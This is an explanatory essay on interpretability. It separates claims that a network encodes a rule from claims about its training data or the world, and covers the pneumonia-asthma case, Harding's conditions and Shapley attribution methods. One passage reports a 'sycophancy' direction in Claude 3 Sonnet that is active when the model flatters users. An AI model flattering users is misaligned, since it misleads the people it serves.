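# What claims about a neural network's learned rules are about

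## What can "the network has learned a rule" mean?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numerical inputs into an output using many internal settings. Training on examples determines those settings; no programmer writes them. So researchers tend to describe a finished network by what it "has learned", such as that brackets must balance or that a certain shadow on an X-ray means disease. Such a statement can be about the network's behavior, its internal workings, the examples, or the part of the world the examples came from. These readings usually agree, so nobody needs to ask which one the speaker meant, but some medical models from the 1990s show how much they can differ.

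*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The project tried many methods, and *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. The researchers still chose logistic regression.

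A rule learned by one of the competing methods put them off. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, applied a rule learner to the question of which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. People could read its rules, and according to Caruana and colleagues, it learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, as Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as being in serious danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner. This early, intensive care worked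 so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Now suppose someone says that a neural network trained on these records has learned that asthma lowers risk. They might mean any of four things:

1. The network's outputs follow the rule: it returns lower risks for patients with asthma.
2. Something inside the network encodes the rule, or encodes asthma, and the network uses it to compute the output.
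3. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others.
4. Asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

The claim about the records is true. Logistic regression found the same pattern in the 1990s, and a newer model that Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets also found it. But every doctor in the story thinks the claim that asthma protects people is false. Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics run a much higher risk without hospital care. No trial backs this up, and none is likely to, since it would mean withholding care from people who need it.

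That leaves the two claims about the network itself. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma rule, Caruana and colleagues write, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Both pieces of evidence here come from somewhere other than the network: the records contain the pattern, and a different model found it there. Caruana told the story again in 2017 and his confidence dropped each time. In the talk abstract quoted above he is "pretty sure", and adds that "we don't really know what it learned". In the slides of a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), the networks "probably" learned it.​

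The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Inferring what the network learned from what is in the records requires a premise about how models learn. Models trained on the same data don't always learn the same patterns. Caruana reports that the newer model also found that chest pain and heart disease go with lower risk, and the rule learner had missed both. A more modest premise, that an accurate model will find whatever a less accurate one has found, has some support. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a large and a small network on the same synthetic data. The large one reproduced the true function closely, while the small one, with more than three times the error, captured only its general shape. But accuracy is averaged over all patients, so a network could be accurate while ignoring the asthma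 entry. The pneumonia records also have entries for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and either might reflect part of the asthmatics' good results.

Better evidence would come from the network's outputs. One could compare its average predicted risk for asthmatics with its average for everyone else. Or one could take each patient without asthma, change the asthma entry to yes and nothing else, and check whether the predicted risk falls. These tests can disagree. If the asthmatics in the records happened to be younger, a network that ignored asthma would still predict a lower average risk for them, but changing the asthma entry would not affect its predictions.

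Tan and colleagues ran a switching test on a credit-scoring network. They suspected that one input, the number of months since a customer's latest account opened, pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. They set that input to a series of values for every customer, and for 70% of customers the prediction rose where it should have fallen. Caruana and colleagues report no such test for asthma in the 1990s networks. They had to decide whether to risk patients' lives on a model nobody could read, and a reasonable suspicion was enough for that decision, though not enough to establish what the network encodes.

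### Networks and the tools for looking inside them

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines many numbers into one and passes it on. A *weight* is a number on a connection that sets how much one neuron's output affects the next. AlexNet, a network for sorting photographs, has over 60 million weights, as Aaron Bornstein notes in *Nautilus*. In a pneumonia network, some weights are on the connections from the asthma entry to the first layer of neurons.

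*Activations* are the numbers that the neurons produce while the network processes one input. The weights are the same for every patient, but the activations for a 30-year-old with asthma will differ from those for an 80-year-old with cancer.

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. The network predicts a patient's risk, and the training program compares the prediction with what happened to the patient, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over thousands of patients.

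The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, including how common each kind of example is. An input drawn the same way is in distribution, and one drawn differently is out of distribution. In the pneumonia records, hospital staff apparently entered normal heart rates as 0, so Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A healthy heart rate recorded as 80 would therefore be out of distribution for a model trained on those records.

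A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they might train one to predict from a pneumonia network's activations whether a patient went to intensive care, which isn't among the network's inputs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in some form, but the network may not use it.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers may instead divide up the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a model trained to rewrite them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. If one direction is active mainly for patients with lung trouble, a researcher might label it "lung disease".

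A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one task. For asthma, it might be a path from the asthma entry through a few neurons to the risk score.

In an *intervention*, researchers change an internal state and observe the effect on the output. If they set that handful of neurons to zero and the predicted risk for asthmatics went up, they would have some evidence that the neurons had been lowering it. Removing a state in this way is called ablation.

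### Two readings and a weaker claim

The weakest thing one can mean by "the network has learned the rule" is conformity: the outputs match the rule, whatever goes on inside. Conformity can come cheap. Take networks with random weights that have never seen a patient. For any given patient, about half of them will return a lower score when the asthma entry switches from no to yes, because flipping the signs of a network's final weights turns a rise into a fall. Nobody would say that those networks had learned anything about asthma. (Whether conformity of a richer sort can amount to tacit knowledge of a rule is an old question in philosophy.)

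People who say a network has "learned" a rule normally mean more than that its behaviour conforms to the rule. They can mean more in two ways, which this report calls the *semantic reading* and the *worldly reading*. On the semantic reading, the claim is about the network: its internal states encode the rule or its terms, and it uses them. On the worldly reading, the claim is about a pattern outside the network that its behaviour tracks. The difference is partly between what philosophers call the vehicle, which is the state that does the representing, and the content, which is what that state represents.

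The semantic reading is easiest to grasp in a model built for reading. The newer model of Caruana and colleagues computes a patient's log-odds of dying, a rescaled probability, as a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing what one input adds to the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. Asthma has its own term, which anyone can look up, and it is negative for patients who have asthma. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, calls models like this glass boxes and distinguishes them from techniques that analyse the outputs of a black box. When he retells the asthma story, he attributes the pattern to the readable model and leaves out the neural networks, which is the safer way to tell it.

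Even a glass-box model leaves some doubt about its insides. Caruana notes in his slides that part of an input's effect can be moved from its own curve into the pairwise terms without changing the predictions. Two models can therefore make the same prediction for every patient and still differ in the asthma term. Conformity can't distinguish them because it concerns only the outputs.

The worldly reading is itself ambiguous, because the pattern outside the network may be in the training data or in what the data describe. Bornstein's article in *Nautilus* describes a network that Abhishek Das, Dhruv Batra and their colleagues trained to answer questions about pictures while viewing only a small patch at a time. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. Apparently, the windows with drapes in its training pictures tended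 to be in bedrooms. Batra commented that machines pick up "facts about the dataset", not facts about the world. The asthma rule is also a fact about the dataset, though it has a sound medical explanation.

### What the difference predicts

The differences between these claims matter even when the network's predictions are good, because the claims lead to different expectations as soon as something changes.

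Suppose a hospital stops sending asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care. The pattern in its new records would weaken or reverse. The network's weights no longer change, so it would still return the same outputs for the same inputs, and its internals would encode the same things as before. Someone who had taken "asthma lowers risk" for a fact about patients would expect the asthmatics to keep doing well at home, and some of them would die. A change in what people use the model for can also matter, even if the hospital changes nothing. Caruana observes that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma pattern, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit has to remove it.

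Conformity and the semantic reading support different predictions about unusual inputs. Even if a network conforms to the asthma rule on every patient in the test set, that alone is little evidence of how it will score the patient with a recorded heart rate of 80. If researchers had found an internal state that stands for asthma and lowers the score whenever it is active, they would have some reason to expect it to lower that patient's score too. In the drapes case, researchers who know that the network relies on beds can predict that it will probably go wrong on a bedroom with bare windows, which its good test scores would not suggest.

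The semantic reading is useful for editing a model. In the additive model, one can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because Caruana and colleagues centre every term to average zero over the training patients, deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged. In logistic regression, one can change a single weight. If a neural network encodes asthma in some definite place, there should be a comparable edit that removes the effect and leaves most other predictions alone. Conformity to the rule doesn't guarantee such an edit, because the effect might be spread over thousands of weights that also affect other predictions. Editing any of these models leaves the records and the patients unchanged.

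Tan and colleagues took records of bicycle rentals, added 1.0 to the rental figure wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, and trained a new network on the changed records. When they reconstructed what the new network computed, they found a bump over only that range. So if the asthma pattern comes from the records, changing the records should change what a new network learns. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to change them: leave out the asthmatics, leave out the asthma entry, or mark every asthmatic as having died.

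Each of these has a flaw. The authors concede that marking asthmatics as dead confuses care with death. Leaving out the asthma entry may just shift the pattern onto related inputs, and by 2017 Caruana was saying that removing such variables cannot solve the problem. Leaving out the asthmatics could make the network's answer for the next asthmatic depend partly on chance. If the asthma entry is 0 for everyone who remains, the weights leading out of it receive no error signal, and in ordinary training they keep their random starting values.

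## How do the semantic and worldly readings differ?

Patient records contain too many related entries for a clean comparison of the two readings, so consider a shop that sorts tiles. It has a box of old tiles on which to train a network. Every red tile in the box is square, every square tile is red, and all of these carry the label "yes". The rest are blue circles with the label "no". The network gives each tile a score:

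score = w₁·red + w₂·square

Here "red" is 1 for a red tile and 0 for any other, "square" is 1 for a square tile and 0 for any other, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. A score of 1 means yes and a score of 0 means no. Three pairs of weights are enough to show the problem:

| Network | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
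| Shape network | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed network | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three networks get every tile in the box right, and so would any pair of weights that adds up to 1. Their outputs differ only for red circles and blue squares, and the box contains neither.

Suppose someone says that one of these networks has learned that squares are positive, meaning that a square tile gets a yes. On the worldly reading, this claim is about the box. It is true if squares really do get a yes and the network's outputs agree with that pattern because it was trained on examples of it. Read this way, the claim is true of all three networks. It is true even of the colour network, whose score doesn't depend on shape, because the red tiles that set its weights were also square.

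The claim might instead be about tiles in general. Suppose the shop accepts square tiles of any colour and rejects everything else. Then "squares are positive" is true of the box and of all the tiles the shop handles, but "red tiles are positive" is true only of the box. The colour network will reject blue squares. So a worldly claim must specify a range of cases, and a network can track a pattern over one range but not over a wider one.

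On the semantic reading, the claim is true if something inside the network encodes squareness and the network uses it to arrive at a yes. The weights determine whether this is so, but the box doesn't, since it is the same in all three cases. The claim is true of the shape network and false of the colour network, which multiplies the shape entry by zero. The mixed network uses squareness, but whether it follows the rule depends on how the shop treats a score of 0.5. If 0.5 counts as a yes, the network accepts any tile that is red or square, so squares are positive. If a yes requires more than 0.5, the network accepts only tiles that are both, and rejects blue squares. So the weights alone don't determine whether the mixed network follows the rule, even though it uses one of the rule's terms.

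The semantic claim can also be true when the worldly one is false. If the shop had always used colour, the shape network would still use squareness, but the rule it had learned would be false. The pneumonia networks would likewise have learned a false rule if they encoded "asthma lowers risk" as a rule about patients.

In networks this small, the score for a single red circle would reveal as much as the weights do, because that score is w₁. In larger networks, outputs rarely reveal this much. Many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task doesn't show which one the network runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a common motive for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its outputs.

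The word "semantic" already has a similar use in this field. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses "semantic interpretation" for the study of which representations a network learns and uses, and "algorithmic interpretation" for that of the operations it performs on them. The semantic reading of a claim about a rule usually needs both, since a rule connects one thing to another.

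### Vehicle and content

When the shape network receives a square tile, the number 1 at its second input is the vehicle, and the content is that the tile is square. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the coast is the content. Williams and colleagues think this distinction is necessary because researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle and the content.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. When it says that "Features are connected by weights", the features must be parts of the network, since weights connect only those. But it also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", and those features belong to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses the word to mean "features of the input", which a network represents as directions in the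 space of its activations. Yet it also says that curve detectors, which are neurons, "are a feature". The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* compares such passages and attributes the apparent contradiction to a confusion of vehicle (what does the representing) with content (what is represented).

Both groups tried to define "feature." Olah and colleagues' glossary defines it as any function that turns the input into a single number. In practice this means a neuron or a direction, so the word refers to a vehicle. A "meaningful feature" is then one that responds to a property people can put into words. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the one that defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also means that squareness, a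 property of tiles, counts as a feature only because of what happens inside networks.

The ambiguity of "feature" usually does little harm, because the context shows which sense the writer means. But it causes confusion in a sentence like "the network learned the features red and square". That sentence is true of the colour network if features are properties that go with a yes in the box, but false if they are internal states that the network uses.

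Williams and colleagues point out that the distinction separates two research questions. The first is what a network represents, for example whether a language model represents real things and their causes or only how words tend to occur together. The second is which internal states represent it, such as single neurons or directions across many neurons. A researcher might have good evidence on one question and almost none on the other.

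Some labels that researchers attach to internal states name a behaviour that accompanies the state, rather than a vehicle or its content. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and labelled one resulting direction "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters the user. But a person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, and Chalmers says the same may be true of the model, so the direction may accompany flattery without representing it.

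### What fixes the content?

The weights show that the shape network uses its second input, but whether that input has anything to do with squares depends on what supplies the number. If an engineer replaces the shape sensor with a colour sensor, the weights stay the same, but the network now uses redness. So a semantic claim can't be purely about the inside of the network.

Philosophers call the general view externalism. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. A person there could have the same internal makeup as someone here and still mean something else by "water". If externalism is right, interpreting a network requires knowledge of its surroundings as well as its computations. Chalmers offers a partial solution, attributing only "narrow" content, which depends on internal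 states alone. An interpreter might say "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" and lose little. The tile network, though, has so little internal structure that the narrow content of its second input would be hardly more than "whatever switches this input on", and nobody could infer squareness from that.

Theories differ on which outside facts determine what a state represents. Chalmers sorts their main principles into information and use. On information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Informational theories, such as Fred Dretske's, focus on correlations in the system's present environment, while teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, focus on those in the environment where the system evolved, or perhaps where it learned. On causal theories, such as Jerry Fodor's, a state represents whatever typically causes it. On use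 principles, a state represents something roughly when it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

These theories can disagree about the tiles. Suppose the shop buys a larger network that takes photographs as input. After training on the same box, the network contains a neuron that is active for every red square and for no blue circle. Engineers change the colour and shape of tiles in the photographs and find that only colour activates the neuron. On a causal theory, the neuron represents redness. On a theory based on correlations during training, redness and squareness are equally good candidates, because every red tile in the box was square and every square tile was red. A use theorist might favour squareness, since the neuron's activity leads to a "yes", the "yes" leads the shop to keep the tile, and the shop wants squares. But "acceptable tile" fits this use just as well,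 and Chalmers notes that use theories often leave content indeterminate.

Everyone in this dispute agrees about how the network works. They accept that colour switches the neuron on and that the box contained only red squares and blue circles. So anyone who says that the neuron "represents squareness" should say which of these facts makes that true. Many theorists now draw on both information and use. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, where use works better.

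The choice of theory decides whether the neuron has made a mistake when a red circle activates it. If the neuron stands for redness, it is correct, and the fault lies in a later step that treats red tiles as acceptable. If it stands for squareness, the neuron itself is wrong. A theory of content has to allow for errors like this one, and a simple appeal to information may not. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, in Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one. If representing were simply carrying information in that sense, nothing could misrepresent. A looser notion, such as correlation, avoids the problem because correlations have exceptions.

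### Harding's conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase them as follows. Let h(x) be a pattern of activations on input x, and let Z be a property. Then h(x) represents Z if three conditions hold:

- **Information:** h(x) shares enough information with Z for a probe to predict Z from it.
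- **Use:** the network uses this information for its task, so removing it makes performance worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong about Z. If researchers copy activations that carry information about Z into a run on another input, the network becomes more likely to treat that input as having Z.

The information condition rules out states unrelated to the property, and the use condition rules out information that is present but unused. For example, the shape entry in the colour network carries perfect information about shape, but it fails the use condition because the network multiplies it by zero.

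The conditions are harder to apply when two properties go together. Suppose that half the tiles in the box are red squares and the rest are blue circles, that the neuron that responds only to colour is either on or off, and that the network says yes exactly when it is on. The neuron's activity then carries one bit of information about colour, but it also carries one bit about shape, so a probe trained on the box could use it to identify squares without error. If researchers hold the neuron at zero, the network rejects every red square and gets half the box wrong, whichever property they think they have removed. If they copy the neuron's activity from a red square into a run on a blue circle, the network's answer changes from no to yes. By these tests, the neuron represents squareness as well as it does redness.

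Harding's conditions can distinguish colour from shape once the researchers add red circles and blue squares, so that all four kinds of tile are equally common. The neuron still carries one bit about colour, but none about shape. Copying its activity from a red circle into a run on a blue circle changes the answer to yes, while copying it from a blue square doesn't change the answer. So whether the conditions can distinguish the two contents depends on the inputs the researchers choose. Williams and colleagues report Harding's own argument that one established technique, Iterative Null Space Projection, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. The technique repeatedly removes from the activations whatever a simple probe can use to predict a property.

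Olah and colleagues met the same problem with photographs. They complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". They argue that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and they support this with several kinds of evidence. The photographs in the dataset that activate these neurons most strongly contain curves, but that alone could be correlation. So they also made artificial images of curves, varying the orientation, curvature and background. The neurons responded only near the expected orientation, and they didn't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They also found that later neurons that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They don't claim to have excluded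 every rare second cause, but their evidence covers both what activates the neurons and how later neurons use their output.

The misrepresentation condition has drawn the most objections. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding and Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who writes about representation in cognitive science, favor it because they want representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. The paper replies that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation can leave the condition out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its purposes, and Chalmers thinks it is a demand on theories of content that does little to determine what a given state represents. The objections seem right if the aim is to decide which content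 a state has, because the tile neuron meets the condition for both redness and squareness on the box, and so the condition doesn't help to choose between them.

*Representation in large language models* also argues that a general account of representation should not tie it to a particular task, as Harding's does. This objection matters less for claims about learned rules, because a rule like "squares are positive" already belongs to a task.

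### From concepts to rules

So far we have considered what a single state represents, but a network could represent every term in a rule without representing the rule. In Chalmers's example, researchers who find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in an AI system still don't know whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They need to identify the proposition, the complete thought that can be true or false.

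Interpreters also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition. If a system represents that members of some group are often refused loans, it might believe this happens or have it as a goal. Chalmers calls the search for both propositions and attitudes propositional interpretability, and contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which looks only for concepts. He thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions, since no dictionary could have a separate direction for every proposition.

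Finding out how a network combines concepts is difficult. If a story mentions Greg, Maria, Italy and France, the concepts for all four can be active at once without showing who lives where. Chalmers describes some progress by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used a "binding probe" to work out which name the network had tied to which country. These probes let them decode statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but the method only covers kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance.

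A further problem is that a learned rule may never appear among the activations. Chalmers distinguishes between occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, and dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. The shape network fits this description. When a square tile arrives, an activation encodes that this tile is square, but no activation encodes "squares are positive". If the rule is encoded anywhere, it is in the weight of 1 from the shape entry to the score.

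Chalmers allows "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. By that standard, a weight of 1 is probably enough for the shape network to have such an attitude. Someone with a stricter standard could say that the weight merely makes the network behave as the rule requires. The old dispute about tacit knowledge begins with this disagreement.

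We can state exactly how the two readings differ by considering propositions. A proposition, unlike a concept on its own, is true or false, so a network can encode a false one. One would study the pneumonia networks, including what their inputs stood for, to find out whether they encoded "asthma lowers risk", but would study patients to find out whether asthma actually lowers risk.

It can also be unclear what a proposition is about. Chalmers asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the question tricky. He leans towards the view that they are also about the world, partly because such models work in a language that already has meanings. So semantic claims, like worldly claims, can be ambiguous between the data and what the data describe. Two researchers could agree that a language model has encoded a rule about bridges but disagree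 about whether the rule concerns steel structures or the word "bridge".

### Is interpretability all about the world?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, would object to any semantic reading that leaves out the world. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he starts from a textbook causal model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth says the model looks easy to interpret because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same equations could describe how the season affects his bedroom temperature and his exercise, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his work the next day. If someone replaced every label with a random string, the model would compute the same thing, but nobody could tell what it was about.

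Wentworth concludes that connecting a model's internal quantities to external things is "exactly what interpretability is all about". A neuron that responds robustly and specifically to trees is interpretable because people know what it corresponds to. Someone still has to check whether a variable labeled "tree" corresponds to trees, and the label doesn't make that check easier.

The pneumonia records support Wentworth's point. Anyone who trusted the label "heart rate" would think the zeros described patients whose hearts had stopped, when they apparently stood for normal readings. A reader of Wentworth's post objected that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters can fairly be called more interpretable than one with 5,000. That seems correct, but it concerns how much work the matching takes, and Wentworth's point is that both models require the same kind of work.

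If he is right, it is a mistake to say that semantic claims are about the inside of the network and worldly claims are about the outside. But the readings still differ, because the two kinds of claim depend on the world for different things. The claim that the shape network encodes "squares are positive" requires squares and something that connects them to the second input. It doesn't require the shop to accept squares. The meaning of the rule's terms depends on the world, but the claim about the network can be true whether or not the rule is.

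Wentworth's tree neuron is also not enough to establish a learned rule, because a neuron could respond to every tree and nothing else without affecting the output. Such a neuron would satisfy Harding's information condition but fail her use condition, and its responses alone would not show that the network follows any rule about trees.

### Does learning remove the difference?

A more ambitious way to combine the readings is to say that training puts the world's structure into the network, which is roughly what Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue. They use "structure" to mean compressibility. A pendulum has structure, for example, because an equation and its starting conditions can replace a long list of its positions. On their account, the natural world has this kind of structure, training data have it because they come from the world, and networks generalise to the extent that they learn or approximate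 it from the data. Internal structure forms in a network as it learns to generalise. If they are right, "the network has learned the rule" could be about both the world and the network, because the pattern in the world and the structure in the network would be the same.

A network that had only memorised its examples would be unlikely to do well on new ones, so one that does has probably picked up some regularity. The wider the range of cases it gets right, the fewer regularities it could be using. If one of the tile networks also got red circles and blue squares right, in a shop that accepts only squares, its weights would have to be (0, 1). It would use squareness because the shop accepts only squares, and the two readings would agree for that reason.

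But all three tile networks generalise perfectly to new red squares and blue circles. The box has plenty of structure in the compressibility sense, since a tile's colour determines its shape and label, and each network uses that structure differently. So we can know that a network generalises by learning the structure in its data without knowing which part of the structure it uses. In larger networks, the question can remain open even if the network succeeds on every input, because different computations can give the same answers. One network might recognise squares by their corners and another by their straight sides, and the two would always agree in a shop that handles only squares and circles.

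Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves draw on this gap when they distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the network, while explanatory faithfulness requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. "Squares are positive" gives the right answer for every tile in the box, so it is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the colour network there, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because the network never computes anything from shape. The second standard would be unnecessary if the structure of the data determined what happens inside a network. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

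Their argument therefore explains why the readings often agree, and it gives a researcher some reason to expect agreement when a network succeeds across very different conditions. But the two claims remain distinct, and the argument doesn't show which structure in the world the network will learn. The pneumonia records reflected the hospitals' habits as well as the effects of the disease, and a network that learned from both could generalise very well for as long as the habits lasted.

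## Can one explanation be true to both the model and the data?

People who use a model often want to know which inputs mattered for one prediction. If a pneumonia network puts a patient's risk at 15% when the average is 10%, they may ask how much of the difference comes from her age and how much from her asthma. Feature attribution methods answer this by dividing the prediction among its "features", which here means inputs, not internal states. To use the most popular of these methods, researchers have to decide whether the answer should describe the model or the data. This decision changes one term in a formula, so we can calculate its effect exactly.

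### Sharing out a prediction

The method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be what a group S of players would earn without the others. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the amount by which the winnings rise when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. With two players, the first one's value is

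φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ is the empty team. The first bracket is player 1's credit for joining first, and the second is the credit for joining last.

In feature attribution, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings, so v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. But a network can't run with entries missing. One has to fill in the unknown entries with values from other patients, run the network many times and average the results. There are two ways to choose the values:

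- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Here f is the model, X is a randomly drawn record, x_S stands for the known values and E means the average. If all we know is that the patient is 80, we fill in the rest of her record from other 80-year-olds.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The "do" means that we set the known entries by hand. We enter 80 for her age and fill in the rest from patients of any age.

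Many papers call these the conditional and marginal forms. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that setting an entry by hand leads to the marginal form because it breaks the link between that entry and the others, which keep their usual distribution. They stress that the "do" applies to the number entered into the program, not to the patient. It isn't applied to the network's internal states either, as it is when interpretability researchers intervene inside a network.

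The model f(x) = x₁ copies its first input and ignores its second. Suppose both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0) with correlation ρ = 0.8, and we want to explain the prediction for the input (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so we have a difference of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

| Known inputs | Observational v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
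|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two forms differ only when x₂ alone is known. Among cases where x₂ is 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8, because the inputs tend to rise together. If we set x₂ to 1 by hand, x₁ still averages 0. The observational credits are therefore

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

or, for any input, x₁ − ρx₂/2 and ρx₂/2. The interventional credits are 1 and 0. So on the observational form, 40% of the credit goes to an input that the model never uses.

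If ρ were 0, the two forms would agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, says that the two forms agree only when the inputs are independent. One explanation can be true to both the model and the data when the inputs are independent, but the entries in a patient's record hardly ever are.

### Mortality, loans and leukaemia

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) introduced the phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data" in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They argue that neither form of explanation is right in general, and support this with three studies that use simple models that add up weighted inputs.

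Chen and colleagues used a model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, based on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index but still calculated its credit. Its interventional credit was zero, but its observational credit was not, because body mass index is correlated with inputs that the model did use. Those inputs got less observational credit than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational credit could help catch a model that depends indirectly on something its designers deliberately excluded, such as a sensitive personal trait, though they admit that simply checking correlations could also find stand-ins for the trait.

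In the second study, the model predicted whether loan applicants would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a model of this kind. The interventional credit of input i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average, which is exactly how far the score (the log-odds of default) falls when input i moves to its average. The result shows what the interventional credits measure, but it isn't independent evidence that they make better advice.

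Real applicants may also be unable to change one input without changing others. Closing a bank account, for example, might change several entries in an applicant's file. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises attribution methods for ignoring this, and proposes crediting each input for both its direct effect and its effects through other inputs. *RelShap* (2026) gives an example in which the model is a weighted sum of two inputs and the first completely determines the second. Accounting for that dependence moves half of the second input's credit to the first.

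In the third study, Chen and colleagues used a model only to learn about biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose 40 of the genes at random. They then simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one input from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero. When they ranked the genes by credit, the observational form recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than the interventional form did. If the Lasso picks the wrong gene from a group, the interventional form gives the right one no credit, but the observational form gives it some because it spreads credit over the group.

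But an Elastic Net, a relative of the Lasso that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, did about as well with interventional credits as the Lasso had done with observational ones. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the observational credits took six hours to calculate. A biologist who chooses a model that treats correlated genes alike could therefore find the genes using credits that are true to the model.

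### Unused inputs and impossible patients

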